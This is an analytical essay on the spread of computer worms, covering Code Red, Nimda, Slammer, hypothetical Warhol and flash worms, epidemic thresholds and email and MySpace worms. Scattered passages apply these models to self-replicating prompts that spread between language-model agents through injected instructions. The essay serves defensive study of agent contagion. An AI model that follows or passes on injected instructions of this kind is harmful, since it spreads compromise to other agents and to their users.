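Early in an outbreak the number of infected machines grows as e^(*Kt*), so it doubles every ln 2/*K* hours. The doubling time is 23 minutes if *K* is 1.8, and 26 minutes if *K* is 1.6, CAIDA's value. But *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes, even though Staniford and his two co-authors also worked on that paper.

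The 37-minute doubling time likely comes from a conversion error, using 1/*K* instead of ln 2/*K*. With CAIDA's *K* of 1.6 per hour, 1/*K* is 37.5 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, an earlier report by the same group (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), equates a compromise rate of 7 per minute with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. That is roughly 1/*K*, whereas ln 2/*K* would be 5.9 seconds. The 37 minutes cannot come from the August outbreak, which the article's graph of Code Red shows, because a *K* of 0.7 per hour would mean doubling every 59 minutes.

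The group does not say how it arrived at 37 minutes, but the arithmetic suggests that it took 1/*K* as the doubling time. The mistake is easy to make, because an infected machine takes 1/*K* on average to find its first victim, and one infected machine has then become two. But across a large population some machines find a victim sooner, and those victims start searching at once, so the total doubles before 1/*K* has passed. In a time of 1/*K*, the number of infected machines grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. If this explanation is right, the true doubling time is 23 to 26 minutes.

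### Code Red II and Nimda

On 4 August a different worm began using the same flaw. Its code contained the name "CodeRedII", although its author had written it separately from Code Red. It left a back door that let anyone control the infected machine. It also targeted nearby addresses more often. Internet addresses consist of four numbers, and in half of its attempts the worm kept the first number of the infected machine's address and chose the rest at random. In three-eighths it kept the first two numbers, and in the remaining eighth it chose from the whole internet.

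Neighbouring addresses often belong to one organisation, which tends to run the same software on many machines. Suppose a block of 65,536 addresses that share their first two numbers contains 100 vulnerable machines. A guess within the block then succeeds about once in 655 tries, compared with once in 12,000 for Code Red. The advantage disappears once the worm has infected all 100. Local scanning also let the worm spread quickly inside a company's private network after it got past the firewall.

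The simple equation does not describe such a worm, because *K* now depends on where a copy is and how many of its neighbours are still uninfected. Staniford and colleagues judged the worm significantly harder to model analytically, since a model would have to include how vulnerable machines cluster. Roessler (2001), in *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*, pointed out that the worm's growth also depended on past infections, not just the current number, because it restarted each machine about a day after infecting it. The worm was also harder to measure, because a site would receive far more infection attempts when machines with similar addresses were infected. CAIDA's large block of addresses contained no vulnerable machines, so it received only the attempts that the worm scattered across the whole internet.

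Nimda, released on 18 September 2001, departs even further from the model. Like the Morris worm, it had several ways of spreading:

- It probed web servers for a different flaw in IIS.
- It emailed itself to addresses that it found on the infected machine.
- It copied itself to folders that machines shared over a network.
- It added attack code to the pages of infected web servers, which then infected visitors.
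- It entered through back doors left by Code Red II and another earlier worm.

At Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, Nimda's probes rose from almost none to nearly 100 per second within half an hour. The worm passed through many firewalls by email, because they let mail in and relied on the mail server to remove anything harmful. Those servers detected worms by matching known patterns, and nobody had written one for Nimda in its first minutes and hours.

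No single *N* or *K* describes Nimda, because each route had its own vulnerable population and speed. A web server could be safe from the probes and still be infected through a shared folder. Infection by one route also led to infection by others, since a personal computer infected by a web page would then probe servers and send mail. Agents that exchange email, edit shared documents and read web pages pose a similar problem, because a compromise rate measured on one of those routes would be little help in estimating the rates on the others.

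## Why did SQL Slammer need minutes where Code Red needed hours?

Like Code Red, SQL Slammer (also known as Sapphire) tried random addresses, but it didn't wait for replies. The whole worm fit into one packet, so an infected machine could attack thousands of addresses per second, compared with about six for Code Red. Slammer began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within about ten minutes.

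### One packet and no reply

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000 and a smaller version of it that came with other products. The part of the program that answered short queries from the network did not check the length of its input, the same flaw that earlier worms had exploited in fingerd and IIS. Microsoft had released a patch six months before the worm appeared.

Code Red attacked IIS, a web server that receives data over TCP. Under this protocol, the sender transmits a packet to open a connection and waits for the other machine to answer before sending its data. Slammer attacked SQL Server's query service, which used UDP, a protocol that lets a machine send data without waiting for an answer.

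Slammer's code was 376 bytes long, or 404 with the headers that direct a packet to its destination. Code Red was about 4,000 bytes, and Nimda about 60,000. Slammer fit in a single packet, which both exploited the flaw and carried the complete worm. The newly infected machine then ran a short loop that generated addresses and sent the packet to each one.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* describes Code Red as latency-limited and Slammer as bandwidth-limited. Latency is the delay in getting a reply, and Code Red's threads spent most of their time waiting for one, often from addresses where nothing would ever answer. Its 99 threads together made 6 scans per second, so each thread spent about 16 seconds on an address. More threads would have helped only up to a point, because each one takes up memory and the processor loses time switching between them.

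Slammer could scan as fast as the infected machine could send packets and its connection could carry them. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, gives a rate of 280 scans per second for each megabit per second of upload capacity, or 28,000 on a 100-megabit connection. The fastest infected machine they directly observed made 26,000 scans per second. Infected machines across the internet averaged about 4,000 in the early phase.

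| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 4,000 bytes | 404 bytes with headers |
| What limited scanning | Waiting for answers | Bandwidth |
| Scans per second per machine | About 6 | About 4,000 at first |
| Machines infected | About 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| *K*, from scanning rate and population | 1.8 per hour | 4.2 per minute |

UDP made a worm as fast as Slammer easy to write, but Moore and colleagues warn that such speed is not peculiar to UDP. With more programming effort, a small worm that needed a connection could also use all the available bandwidth.

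### Checking the doubling time

Moore and colleagues report that in the first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. The formula for random scanning, *K* = *sN*/2³², provides a check. With 4,000 scans per second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, it gives

*K* = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.070 per second,

or 4.2 new victims per minute for each infected machine. The doubling time, ln 2/*K*, is then 9.9 seconds. That is reasonably close, since 75,000 is a minimum. At the same scanning rate, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds would require about 88,000 vulnerable machines.

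However, like the 37 minutes given for Code Red, the published 8.5 seconds is probably 1/*K*, where *K* is 7 per minute. A graph in *Inside the Slammer Worm* fits a curve with a similar *K*, 6.7, to firewall logs that the DShield project collected from many networks. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) later called 8.5 seconds the "time constant" of the worm's early growth, a term that normally means 1/*K*.

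| Starting point | *K* per minute | Doubling time | Implied vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 machines | 4.2 | 9.9 s | 75,000 |
| Doubling time of 8.5 s | 4.9 | 8.5 s | 88,000 |
| *K* of 7 per minute | 7 | 5.9 s | 125,000 |

All three rows assume 4,000 scans per second, a rough average. Even the largest population is consistent with the group's statement that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines, "perhaps considerably more".

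A worm that scans fast can spread quickly even when few machines are vulnerable. With 20,000 potential victims and Code Red's 6 scans per second, a worm would need about four days to infect half of them. At 4,000 scans per second it would need about nine minutes, if congestion did not slow it. Moore and colleagues concluded that less popular software had become a practical target. For the same reason, a small group of agents that write to one another constantly could be more exposed to contagion than a large group that rarely does.

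### What the monitors could not see

The researchers tracked Slammer much as CAIDA had tracked Code Red. Their monitors effectively covered about 262,000 addresses, or 1 in every 16,384 on the internet. The most accurate early record came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin that logged every packet, but data collection there failed about two minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak.

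A fault in how Slammer generated addresses made its victims harder to count. The worm calculated each address by multiplying the previous one by a constant, adding a second constant, and keeping the last 32 bits. With well-chosen constants, such a generator goes through all 4.3 billion addresses before repeating. Slammer's author apparently got the sign of the second constant wrong and also failed to clear a processor register, so leftover data altered the constant again. As a result, two of the 32 bits never changed while a copy ran, so each copy could reach at most a quarter of the internet, and some could reach far less.

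Each copy of Slammer covered only part of the internet, but this hardly slowed the worm. Each copy took its starting value from the number of milliseconds since its machine had started up, so different copies, unlike those of the first Code Red, covered different parts of the internet and together covered all of it.

The fault mattered more to the researchers, because many infected machines never sent a packet to any monitored address, however long they ran. The monitors could still measure the worm's total scanning rate, since the copies' combined traffic was spread evenly, but they could not count all the machines. The figure of 75,000, based on the 74,856 distinct addresses recorded in the first 30 minutes, is therefore a lower bound. The researchers also could not tell when a particular machine became infected, and nobody found the first one.

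The figure of 90% in ten minutes is an inference from the scanning rate. After about three minutes, the worm was making more than 55 million scans per second, enough to send as many packets as there are internet addresses every 78 seconds. At that rate, random scanning would hit 90% of addresses in about three minutes. Moore and colleagues say a little over ten minutes, without showing the calculation. They may have allowed for networks that congestion had cut off. "Within one minute, the game was over", Johannes Ullrich, who ran DShield, told CBS News in *Internet Worm's Potential Is Scary*.

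### How Slammer choked its own growth

For about 40 seconds, Slammer followed the random constant spread model that had described Code Red. Then the scanning rate levelled off much more abruptly than the model predicts.

In the model, every new victim adds as much scanning as the one before. Vern Paxson explained to a network operators' mailing list in 2004 that this failed for Slammer because a single infected machine could often fill the link between its site and the internet. Further infections behind the same link then added nothing to the worm's total scanning. Code Red used little bandwidth, so ten infected machines at a site scanned about ten times as fast as one.

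Limited network capacity greatly reduced Slammer's total scanning rate. If 75,000 machines had each kept up the early rate of 4,000 scans per second, the worm would have made 300 million scans per second and needed nearly a terabit per second of capacity. The measured peak was 55 million scans per second, or about 730 per machine, less than a fifth of the early rate. *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms* later reproduced Slammer's total scanning rate with equations that include this network limit.

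Congestion slowed Slammer too late to protect many machines. By then, copies were already scanning from many sites, and even at the reduced rate they could reach most of the internet within minutes.

### Cash machines and an emergency centre

Slammer had no payload. Like the Morris worm, it did damage by copying itself, but its copies also used up the network capacity that uninfected machines needed.

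In Bellevue, near Seattle, the worm disabled data-entry terminals at a 911 emergency centre. According to CBS News, dispatchers for two suburban police departments and at least 14 fire departments used paper and pencil for hours. Bank of America confirmed that many customers could not use its 13,000 cash machines (ATM Marketplace, *BofA ATMs impacted by computer worm*, 2003). A spokeswoman said many, if not most, of the machines were working again by mid-afternoon.

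Moore and colleagues attribute most of the disruption to infected machines flooding their own organisations' networks. John Kristoff, then a network operator at DePaul University, recalls in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that a handful of infected machines filled the university's external connection. Desktop machines at the time commonly had 100-megabit connections, and the network backbone they shared often had only ten times that capacity.

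Some network equipment also crashed. Routers and switches had to handle a huge volume of data, many packets, and a constant stream of new destinations. Some destinations were multicast addresses, which represent groups of machines and require routers to keep extra records. Several switches at Berkeley needed resetting even after staff had removed the infected machines.

The large networks that carry traffic between providers mostly kept working. That helped the worm's packets reach smaller networks, many of which could not handle them.

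### Filtering after the infection

Slammer was unusually easy to filter. It sent all its packets to UDP port 1434 (a port is a number that tells a machine which program should receive a packet). Few organisations needed to receive outside traffic on that port, so administrators could block it at a router with little effect on anything else. Moore and colleagues note that if the worm had used the port for web pages or for looking up internet names, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

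Kristoff recalls that private groups of security specialists recommended the filter almost at once and that many sites had installed it within an hour. Weaver and colleagues date a "substantial response" to two or three hours after the outbreak began, late on a Friday night in the United States. Both accounts can be true if the first filters covered too little of the internet to reduce the total much. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory contained the worm within two hours of discovering it, according to its *Lab Quickly Clamps Down on Slammer Worm* (2003).

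The filters relieved congestion but protected almost no vulnerable machines, because the worm had infected nearly all of them before anyone installed the first filter. Administrators could at least tell from the congestion that something was wrong. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that stopped scanning after ten minutes could have stayed hidden on more than 75,000 machines, and that the attack would then probably have taken hours or days to identify. They concluded that defences against such worms would have to be automatic.

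Kristoff limited the UDP traffic that each part of his campus network could send outside, typically to a tenth of the connection's capacity. Such a limit takes effect before anyone has identified a worm, and when part of the network reaches the limit, administrators know where to look.

### The Warhol worm

Researchers had predicted worms this fast before Slammer appeared. Soon after Code Red, Nicholas Weaver proposed that a worm could infect every vulnerable server in under fifteen minutes, and called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame. Staniford (2001), in *Flash Worms*, described a variant on 16 August 2001 that would need less than thirty seconds. Staniford (2001), in *Flash Worms and congestion*, quotes Jose Nazario's complaint that people were accepting both predictions without understanding "basic elements of dynamics".

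The Warhol worm would improve on random scanning in two ways. Its author would list likely targets in advance to shorten the slow start. Its copies would then coordinate their searches so that they rarely tried the same address twice, shortening the slow finish, when almost every vulnerable machine is already infected.

In 2002, Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines, with 100 scans per second and a list of 10,000 targets. It infected 99.99% of them in about 15 minutes, while a worm that scanned randomly at the same speed took just under an hour.

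The logistic equation shows how much each improvement contributes. With these numbers *K* is about 25 per hour, so a random scanner takes 30 minutes to spread from one machine to half the population, and another 22 minutes to reach 99.99%. If every target on the list is vulnerable and the worm infects them all almost immediately, reaching half the population takes 8 minutes instead of 30. Coordination must account for most of the remaining saving, since the list does not speed up the spread from half the population to 99.99%.

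Slammer matched the Warhol worm's speed without either improvement. Weaver and colleagues found no sign that its author had used a target list. Early in its spread, Slammer scanned on average 40 times as fast as the simulated worm, which more than made up for the wasted guesses. The simulation assumed that every machine could always reach every other, and the congestion Slammer caused showed that the sceptics were right to ask about traffic.

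### The flash worm

A flash worm would use a list of nearly every vulnerable machine, compiled by its author before release, instead of guessing addresses. Each copy would pass on parts of the list to the machines it infected. Staniford and colleagues estimated in 2002 that such a worm could infect almost all vulnerable servers in under thirty seconds. Two years later, Staniford, Moore and colleagues wrote that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time.

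"The Top Speed of Flash Worms" (2004) simulated a worm about the size of Slammer spreading among one million vulnerable machines. The starting machine infected about 9,000 others, and each of those infected about 100 more. The worm reached 95% of the million in 510 milliseconds and 99% in 1.2 seconds. A version that had to open TCP connections reached 95% in 1.3 seconds.

At that speed, the time packets take to cross the internet becomes a major part of the total time. The researchers took their delays from measurements to more than a million destinations, averaging 103 milliseconds one way. The worm would send few packets to useless addresses, so it would not slow its own spread through congestion as Slammer did. They estimated its total traffic at around 10 gigabits per second, compared with a peak of 165 for Slammer.

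The result depends on several favourable assumptions:

- The starting machine can send worm packets at 750 megabits per second.
- The machines that pass the worm on are as fast as the top 5% of those infected by Witty, a later single-packet worm.
- Every address on the list belongs to a vulnerable machine.

An imperfect list would hurt some designs much more than others. If a fifth of the addresses were wrong, the worm in the simulation would miss about 36% of its targets, because some machines that should have passed it on would never become infected. In a design where each machine infects only two others, the worm reaches most of its targets through a chain of nearly twenty machines, and the same error rate would stop it almost completely.

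Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, calculated that ordering transmissions by delay and bandwidth would nearly double a flash worm's speed with a million machines. In 2004, Staniford, Moore and colleagues knew of no flash worm outside simulations.

Hindocha and Chien estimated how fast a worm could spread through instant-messaging contact lists. Such a worm would need no prepared map of the internet, and they estimated that it would infect 500,000 machines in 6 to 157 seconds, depending on the assumed number of contacts and the delay at each step. Self-replicating prompts could use contact lists in the same way, but the delay at each step would include the time before the receiving agent reads the message and writes its own.

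## What did later epidemic models add about recovery, networks and dying out?

In the logistic equation, an infected machine stays infected forever, so any worm with a compromise rate above zero eventually reaches the whole vulnerable population. A lower rate only delays this. Most computer viruses have never come close to spreading that far. In the early 1990s, the IBM researchers Kephart and White reported in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* that their collection held more than 600 viruses they had never seen in a real incident. Models in which machines can recover help explain why most viruses spread so little.

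### Recovery and the threshold

Suppose infected machines recover at a rate δ, so that in a short interval *dt* a fraction δ *dt* of them stop spreading the worm. If a recovered machine is immediately vulnerable again, the logistic equation needs one more term:

*da/dt* = *Ka*(1 − *a*) − δ*a*.

Epidemiologists call this the SIS model, for susceptible, infected, susceptible. Early in an outbreak the infected fraction *a* is tiny, so it changes at the rate *K* − δ. It grows if *K* is larger than δ and shrinks if *K* is smaller, so the epidemic threshold is *K* = δ. Above the threshold, growth stops when new infections and recoveries balance, at *a* = 1 − δ/*K*.

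If recovery makes a machine immune, the model has to track the fraction still vulnerable, *x*, and the fraction recovered, *c*:

*dx/dt* = −*Kxa*, *da/dt* = *Kxa* − δ*a*, *dc/dt* = δ*a*.

This is the SIR model (R for removed), which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. The threshold is the same, because *x* starts close to 1, but now every outbreak ends, since it uses up the vulnerable machines. Dividing the first equation by the third gives *dx/dc* = −(*K*/δ)*x*, so *x* = e^(−(*K*/δ)*c*). When the outbreak is over, nobody is infected, and the fraction that ever caught the worm, *z*, satisfies

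1 − *z* = e^(−(*K*/δ)*z*).

In an otherwise uninfected population, an infected machine infects *K* others per hour and recovers after an average of 1/δ hours. It therefore causes an average of *K*/δ new infections before it recovers. This ratio is the reproduction number, *R*.

For example, suppose each infected machine infects another every two hours, and administrators take four hours on average to clean it. Then *K* is 0.5, δ is 0.25 and *R* is 2. The number of infected machines at first doubles every 2.8 hours. If administrators instead take an hour and a half on average, *R* is 0.75, and the number halves about every four hours. An outbreak that starts on 100 machines then leads to about 100/(1 − 0.75) = 400 infections in total, including the first 100, whether the network has ten thousand machines or ten million.

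| *R* | Share infected in the long run, without immunity | Share ever infected, with immunity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0% | Close to 0% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

### Repairs and congestion in Code Red

Code Red infected roughly 350,000 machines on 19 July 2001, and more than 150,000 of them had stopped sending probes by midnight. The number of probes also fell over the last four hours, which doesn't fit the logistic model because its curve never falls.

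The SIR model allows a decline, but Zou and colleagues thought it left out too much. Their two-factor model adds the patching of machines that the worm had not reached, and the congestion that slowed its scanning. Uninfected machines become immune faster as the total number of infections rises, because more people have heard of the worm. The compromise rate falls as the number of infected machines grows:

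*K* = *K*₀(1 − *a*)³.

When 30% of the population is spreading the worm, this factor cuts *K* to about a third of its initial value. The effect needs to be large because Zou and colleagues chose values that give an initial *R* of 16, at which an ordinary SIR outbreak would infect practically every vulnerable machine.

With those values, the curve for infected machines falls during the evening, much as the data do. The two-factor model also estimates that roughly 60% of vulnerable servers had been infected by 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and his co-authors had concluded from the logistic curve that almost all of them had been.

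It is hard to say how much better the model fits, because Zou and colleagues laid their curves over the data without measuring the error. They also chose the parameters to match that day's record, and a model with more adjustable parameters will usually fit better. The decline in the evening is good evidence that something was removing infected machines. The 60% figure is less well supported, because it comes from the model and nobody had counted the vulnerable servers that escaped infection. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that predicting a future worm would require a way to find the parameters beforehand.

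### Why most viruses stayed rare

Before the web, PC viruses spread mainly when people exchanged diskettes and programs. In 1991 Kephart and White modelled this as a graph, with an arrow from each machine to every machine it could infect directly. If a machine has ⟨*k*⟩ contacts on average and a virus crosses each link at a rate β, then an infected machine initially infects others at a rate *K* = β⟨*k*⟩. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008) restates their result: the virus dies out when β/δ is less than 1/⟨*k*⟩, where δ is the rate at which infected machines are cured. A virus can therefore fail because it copies itself too slowly, because people exchange too few programs, or because users find it too soon.

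Kephart and White then followed a large population of PC users, mostly in American companies, who ran antivirus software and reported infections to a central office. An incident began when a virus entered from outside and ended when staff removed it. The average incident involved 3.4 PCs while companies were introducing these measures, and 1.6 in 1991. If every incident started with one infected PC, the average size would be 1/(1 − *R*), which implies that *R* fell from about 0.7 to 0.4. This conversion is rough because some incidents had a size of zero, when users detected the virus on a diskette before it infected a PC.

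Kephart and White concluded that the population they studied was below the epidemic threshold. Some of the same viruses seemed to be above it elsewhere. Incidents with the Stoned virus, for example, kept rising. *R* depends on the population as well as the virus, so one organisation can stop a virus from spreading internally while the rest of the world keeps reintroducing it. For this reason, Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*, recommended central reporting and response.

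The threshold helps explain why some viruses failed to spread, but it explains less about those that did. Even viruses that spread for years infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In the model without immunity, a virus can persist on fewer than 1% of computers only if *R* is between 1 and 1.01, and it is unlikely that so many viruses would fall within that narrow range. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) partly explains the low infection levels by the way people exchanged software. They did so mostly within small groups, so a virus soon ran out of new machines nearby and spread more slowly than exponentially.

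### Networks with a few very well-connected members

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, proposed another answer. They studied records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Many disappeared within two months. Those that survived remained rare but had typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, depending on the type, even though antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks.

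The two physicists attributed the effect to the shape of the network. In a scale-free network, the share of members with *k* links is proportional to *k*^(−γ), with γ usually between 2 and 3. Most members have a few links, while a small number, called hubs, have very many. A hub is easy to infect because many members can reach it, and once infected it can infect all of them.

If the links are otherwise random, the threshold for β/δ is ⟨*k*⟩/⟨*k*²⟩, where ⟨*k*²⟩ is the average of the squared number of links. Squaring gives hubs a very large weight. As a scale-free network grows, its largest hubs gain more links, so ⟨*k*²⟩ increases without limit and the threshold falls towards zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found no threshold in simulated networks of up to 8.5 million members.

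An infection that spreads weakly persists in such a network, but at a very low level. The simulated networks had about six links per member, and for them the infected share is approximately

*a* = 2e^(−δ/(3β)).

At a β/δ of 0.065, this gives 1.2%. If every member had about six links, a virus would persist only if β/δ exceeded 1/6, or 0.167, so this one would die out. Hubs can therefore explain how a virus stays both rare and persistent without *R* being almost exactly 1.

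Alun Lloyd, who had studied the same question with Robert May, objected in eWeek that the model lets a cured machine catch the virus again and go on spreading it. Zou and colleagues similarly object to using the SIS model for a single worm, because a patched machine is usually immune. Immunity undermines the claim that infections persist, since an infection eventually runs out of hosts, but hubs still help it spread early on. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié proved in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that large outbreaks can occur in random networks of this type even when no machine can be infected twice.

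The result also depends on extreme hubs. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, networks with γ above 4 have the same epidemic properties as networks without hubs.

### A threshold for any network

Chakrabarti and colleagues found a threshold that doesn't depend on assuming a particular kind of network. They describe a network by its adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for each member and a 1 wherever two members have a link. An infection dies out if

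β/δ < 1/λ₁,

where λ₁ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. For a connected network, λ₁ has a simple meaning. Give each member a positive score such that the scores of its neighbours add up to the same multiple of its own score, whichever member you pick. That multiple is λ₁.

In a small network, a hub is linked to four outer members, who have no links to each other. If the hub has a score of 2 and the others 1 each, the scores of the hub's neighbours add up to 4, and each outer member's only neighbour scores 2. Both totals are twice the member's own score, so λ₁ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. Using the average number of links, 1.6, would have put the threshold at 0.625. The difference is much larger with 10,000 outer members. λ₁ is then the square root of 10,000, or 100, so the threshold is 0.01, whereas using the average number of links, almost exactly 2, would put it at about 0.5.

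The eigenvalue matters because the number of routes an infection can take over *h* hops grows roughly as λ₁ to the power *h*. Each hop also multiplies the expected number of infections by about β/δ, so the product (β/δ)λ₁ acts as *R*.

Chakrabarti and colleagues calculated λ₁ for several networks, including two built from email records. The averages and thresholds below follow from their figures.

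| Network | Members | Average links | Threshold from average | λ₁ | Threshold from λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 256 | 7.7 | 0.130 | 8.7 | 0.115 |
| Email at a research institution | 1,049 | 70.6 | 0.014 | 83.5 | 0.012 |
| Email of Enron employees and contacts | 33,696 | 21.5 | 0.047 | 118.4 | 0.008 |
| Connections between internet operators | 11,461 | 5.7 | 0.175 | 75.2 | 0.013 |

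The average gives a reasonable estimate of the threshold for the research institution's network but overstates it more than fivefold for the Enron network. In simulations on these networks, infections switched from dying out to surviving at about the value predicted from λ₁.

*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends the result to a wide range of models, including those with immunity, and shows that the network affects the threshold only through λ₁. With immunity, however, exceeding the threshold does not guarantee a large outbreak. Draief and colleagues give the example of a ring, where each member has two neighbours and λ₁ is 2. The infection can spread in only two directions, and it stops in each direction as soon as one member fails to pass it on. Unless transmission is certain, the outbreak stays small however large the ring is.

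Where an infection starts can also matter. In the earlier example of a hub with 10,000 outer members, suppose an infected member has a 0.5% chance of infecting each neighbour before becoming immune. An outbreak that starts at the hub infects about 50 others on average. One that starts at an outer member infects about 0.25 others on average, because it usually doesn't reach the hub.

### Why Code Red had no hubs

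During the August 2001 outbreaks, a site that tracked security incidents cited Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's work to explain how slow worms could spread widely. On 7 August, Roessler replied that their work did not apply to Code Red. The internet's physical connections might well be scale-free, but Code Red could try any address from any infected machine, so every vulnerable server was in effect directly connected to every other.

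Such a complete network has no hubs, because each of its *N* members has *N* − 1 links. λ₁ is also *N* − 1, so the eigenvalue result gives the same threshold as the simple model. This is why the logistic equation could leave out the internet's layout. Roessler thought the scale-free model was plausible for traditional viruses and possibly for the Morris worm, which found its targets in the files of the machines it captured.

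The relevant network therefore links each machine to those it can infect directly. For language-model agents, this means linking each agent to those that read its output.

### How an outbreak with R above 1 can still die out

None of these equations accounts for chance, yet a single infected machine may recover before it infects another. A branching process models the early stage by following each infection's descendants separately. It assumes that these lines of infection don't affect one another, which is reasonable while almost all machines are uninfected.

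Let *D* be the chance that an outbreak starting from one machine dies out. If the machine infects others at a rate *K* and recovers at a constant rate δ, the next thing that happens to it is a recovery with probability δ/(*K* + δ), which ends the outbreak. Otherwise it infects another machine. There are then two infected machines, and both of their lines have to die out, which has a probability of *D*². So

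*D* = δ/(*K* + δ) + [*K*/(*K* + δ)]*D*².

The solutions are 1 and δ/*K*. The smaller one applies, so when *R* is above 1, *D* is 1/*R*.

With an *R* of 2, half of all outbreaks that start on one machine fail. In a third of all outbreaks the first machine infects no others, and 47% have ended by the third generation of infections. An outbreak that survives past the third generation will almost certainly become large. Starting on ten machines reduces the chance of failure to (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

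Outbreaks with the same *R* can have different chances of dying out early. With an *R* of 2, the chance that one case fails to take off falls from 50% to 20% if every machine stays infected for the same length of time, because none recovers unusually early. In that version, which follows from the complete-network model of Draief and colleagues, the chance that one case takes off equals the share of the population that a large outbreak reaches.

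A virus can die out by chance even when its *R* is above 1. This may have happened to some of Kephart and White's 600 viruses because their writers released only a copy or two. Likewise, one trial in which a self-replicating prompt stops after a few hops does not show that its *R* is below 1.

Zou and colleagues ran their model 100 times and found that luck had almost no effect, as the results never differed by more than 0.23% of the population. But each run started with ten infected machines. Early on, each of these tried to infect others at regular intervals, and nearly every attempt found a new victim, so an outbreak was unlikely to fail.

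Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, used a branching process to design an automatic defence that stops a worm early. Against Code Red, such a defence could have cut off every machine after 6,000 random guesses. About one guess in 12,000 found a vulnerable server, so this limit would have kept *R* at 0.5 and the worm would have died out however fast it scanned.

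### What to check before using these models

Before applying these models to language-model agents, researchers need to define recovery. A computer infected with Code Red was vulnerable again immediately if its owner only restarted it, but immune if the owner also patched it, so the outbreak included both temporary and permanent recovery. Treating all recoveries as permanent would make a worm look easier to eliminate than it is.

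A user of the model also needs a map of who directly contacts whom. Chakrabarti and colleagues assume that every link works both ways and carries infection at the same rate. Links in email address books often go only one way, since a person can write to somebody who never writes back. A map that leaves out a few hubs can give a badly wrong threshold even if it includes nearly all the members.

The branching calculation requires infections to succeed or fail independently. If ten machines run identical software, an attack may work on all of them or on none. An average of one infection per ten machines could then come from an attack that infects all ten machines one time in ten and none the rest of the time.

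The rates may change during an outbreak, as administrators react or the network slows down, and a rate measured in one setting may not apply in another. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculate from published prompt-injection rates that a channel with ten readers is enough for one compromised agent to start an outbreak, even with the most resistant model in the benchmark they use. With ten readers, *R* exceeds 1 if more than one in ten becomes infectious. But an agent counts towards *R* only if it both follows the injected instruction and passes on a version that works on the next reader.

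## Which earlier worms travelled inside messages and pages that people already exchanged?

Unlike Code Red and Slammer, which could try any address on the internet, a self-replicating prompt goes only where an infected agent already writes. Worms that spread through the mail people sent one another and the web pages they visited had the same limitation. The first well-known one appeared almost a year before the Morris worm.

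### Three worms that came by mail

In December 1987, users of IBM mainframes began receiving a program called Christmas Tree EXEC. A student at the Clausthal University of Technology in Germany wrote the program, according to WordDisk's *Christmas Tree EXEC*. When somebody ran it, it drew a Christmas tree on the screen and sent itself to everyone in that person's contacts file.

CHRISTMA EXEC arrived as readable text in a scripting language. Vumetric's *The CHRISTMA EXEC network worm* (2022) suggests that most people would have recognised it as program code and ignored the details. It had no destructive payload, but its copies used so much capacity that they disrupted a European academic network, an American one and IBM's own. In a comment on the Sophos website, Paul Ducklin recalled that the worm started on the European network, while a reader of the site thought it had started inside IBM.

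Melissa appeared on Friday 26 March 1999 as a Word document attached to an email. The document contained a macro, a small program that Word could run when someone opened the file. According to an advisory by CERT/CC (1999), the response team created after the Morris worm, the macro mailed the infected document to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it could read. If an entry was a mailing list, every subscriber received a copy. The subject line included the sender's name, and the message described the attachment as a document the recipient had asked for.

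By Monday Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers, and one site reported 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. Melissa mailed itself to 50 recipients per address book, so the outbreak could grow if slightly more than one in 50 opened the document on a machine that had Outlook and allowed macros. In its FAQ on Melissa, CERT/CC (1999) declined to call it a worm because a user had to act before it could spread.

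A year later, CERT/CC (2000) was less strict and called Love Letter, also known as ILOVEYOU, a worm, although it too usually needed somebody to open an attachment. Love Letter mailed itself to every entry in the victim's Outlook address books. It also spread through chat channels and shared folders, and it replaced some of the victim's files with copies of itself. By 8 May, four days after the first advisory, CERT/CC had reports of more than 500,000 affected systems at over 650 sites.

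Most recipients of the Love Letter worm probably knew the sender, so the familiar advice to distrust attachments from strangers gave them little protection. Administrators could delete messages with the subject "ILOVEYOU", but a variant soon arrived with the subject "fwd: Joke".

### Samy on MySpace

The Samy worm spread through profile pages on MySpace, then the most popular social network. Its author, who called himself Samy, found a way to put JavaScript, code that a web browser runs, into his own profile. When a logged-in user viewed the page, the code made the viewer's browser send Samy a friend request, add "samy is my hero" to the viewer's profile, and copy the code there too. Anyone who then viewed that profile caught the worm without having to open or approve anything. The worm relied on a flaw in how MySpace filtered what users posted and did not need a flaw in their browsers.

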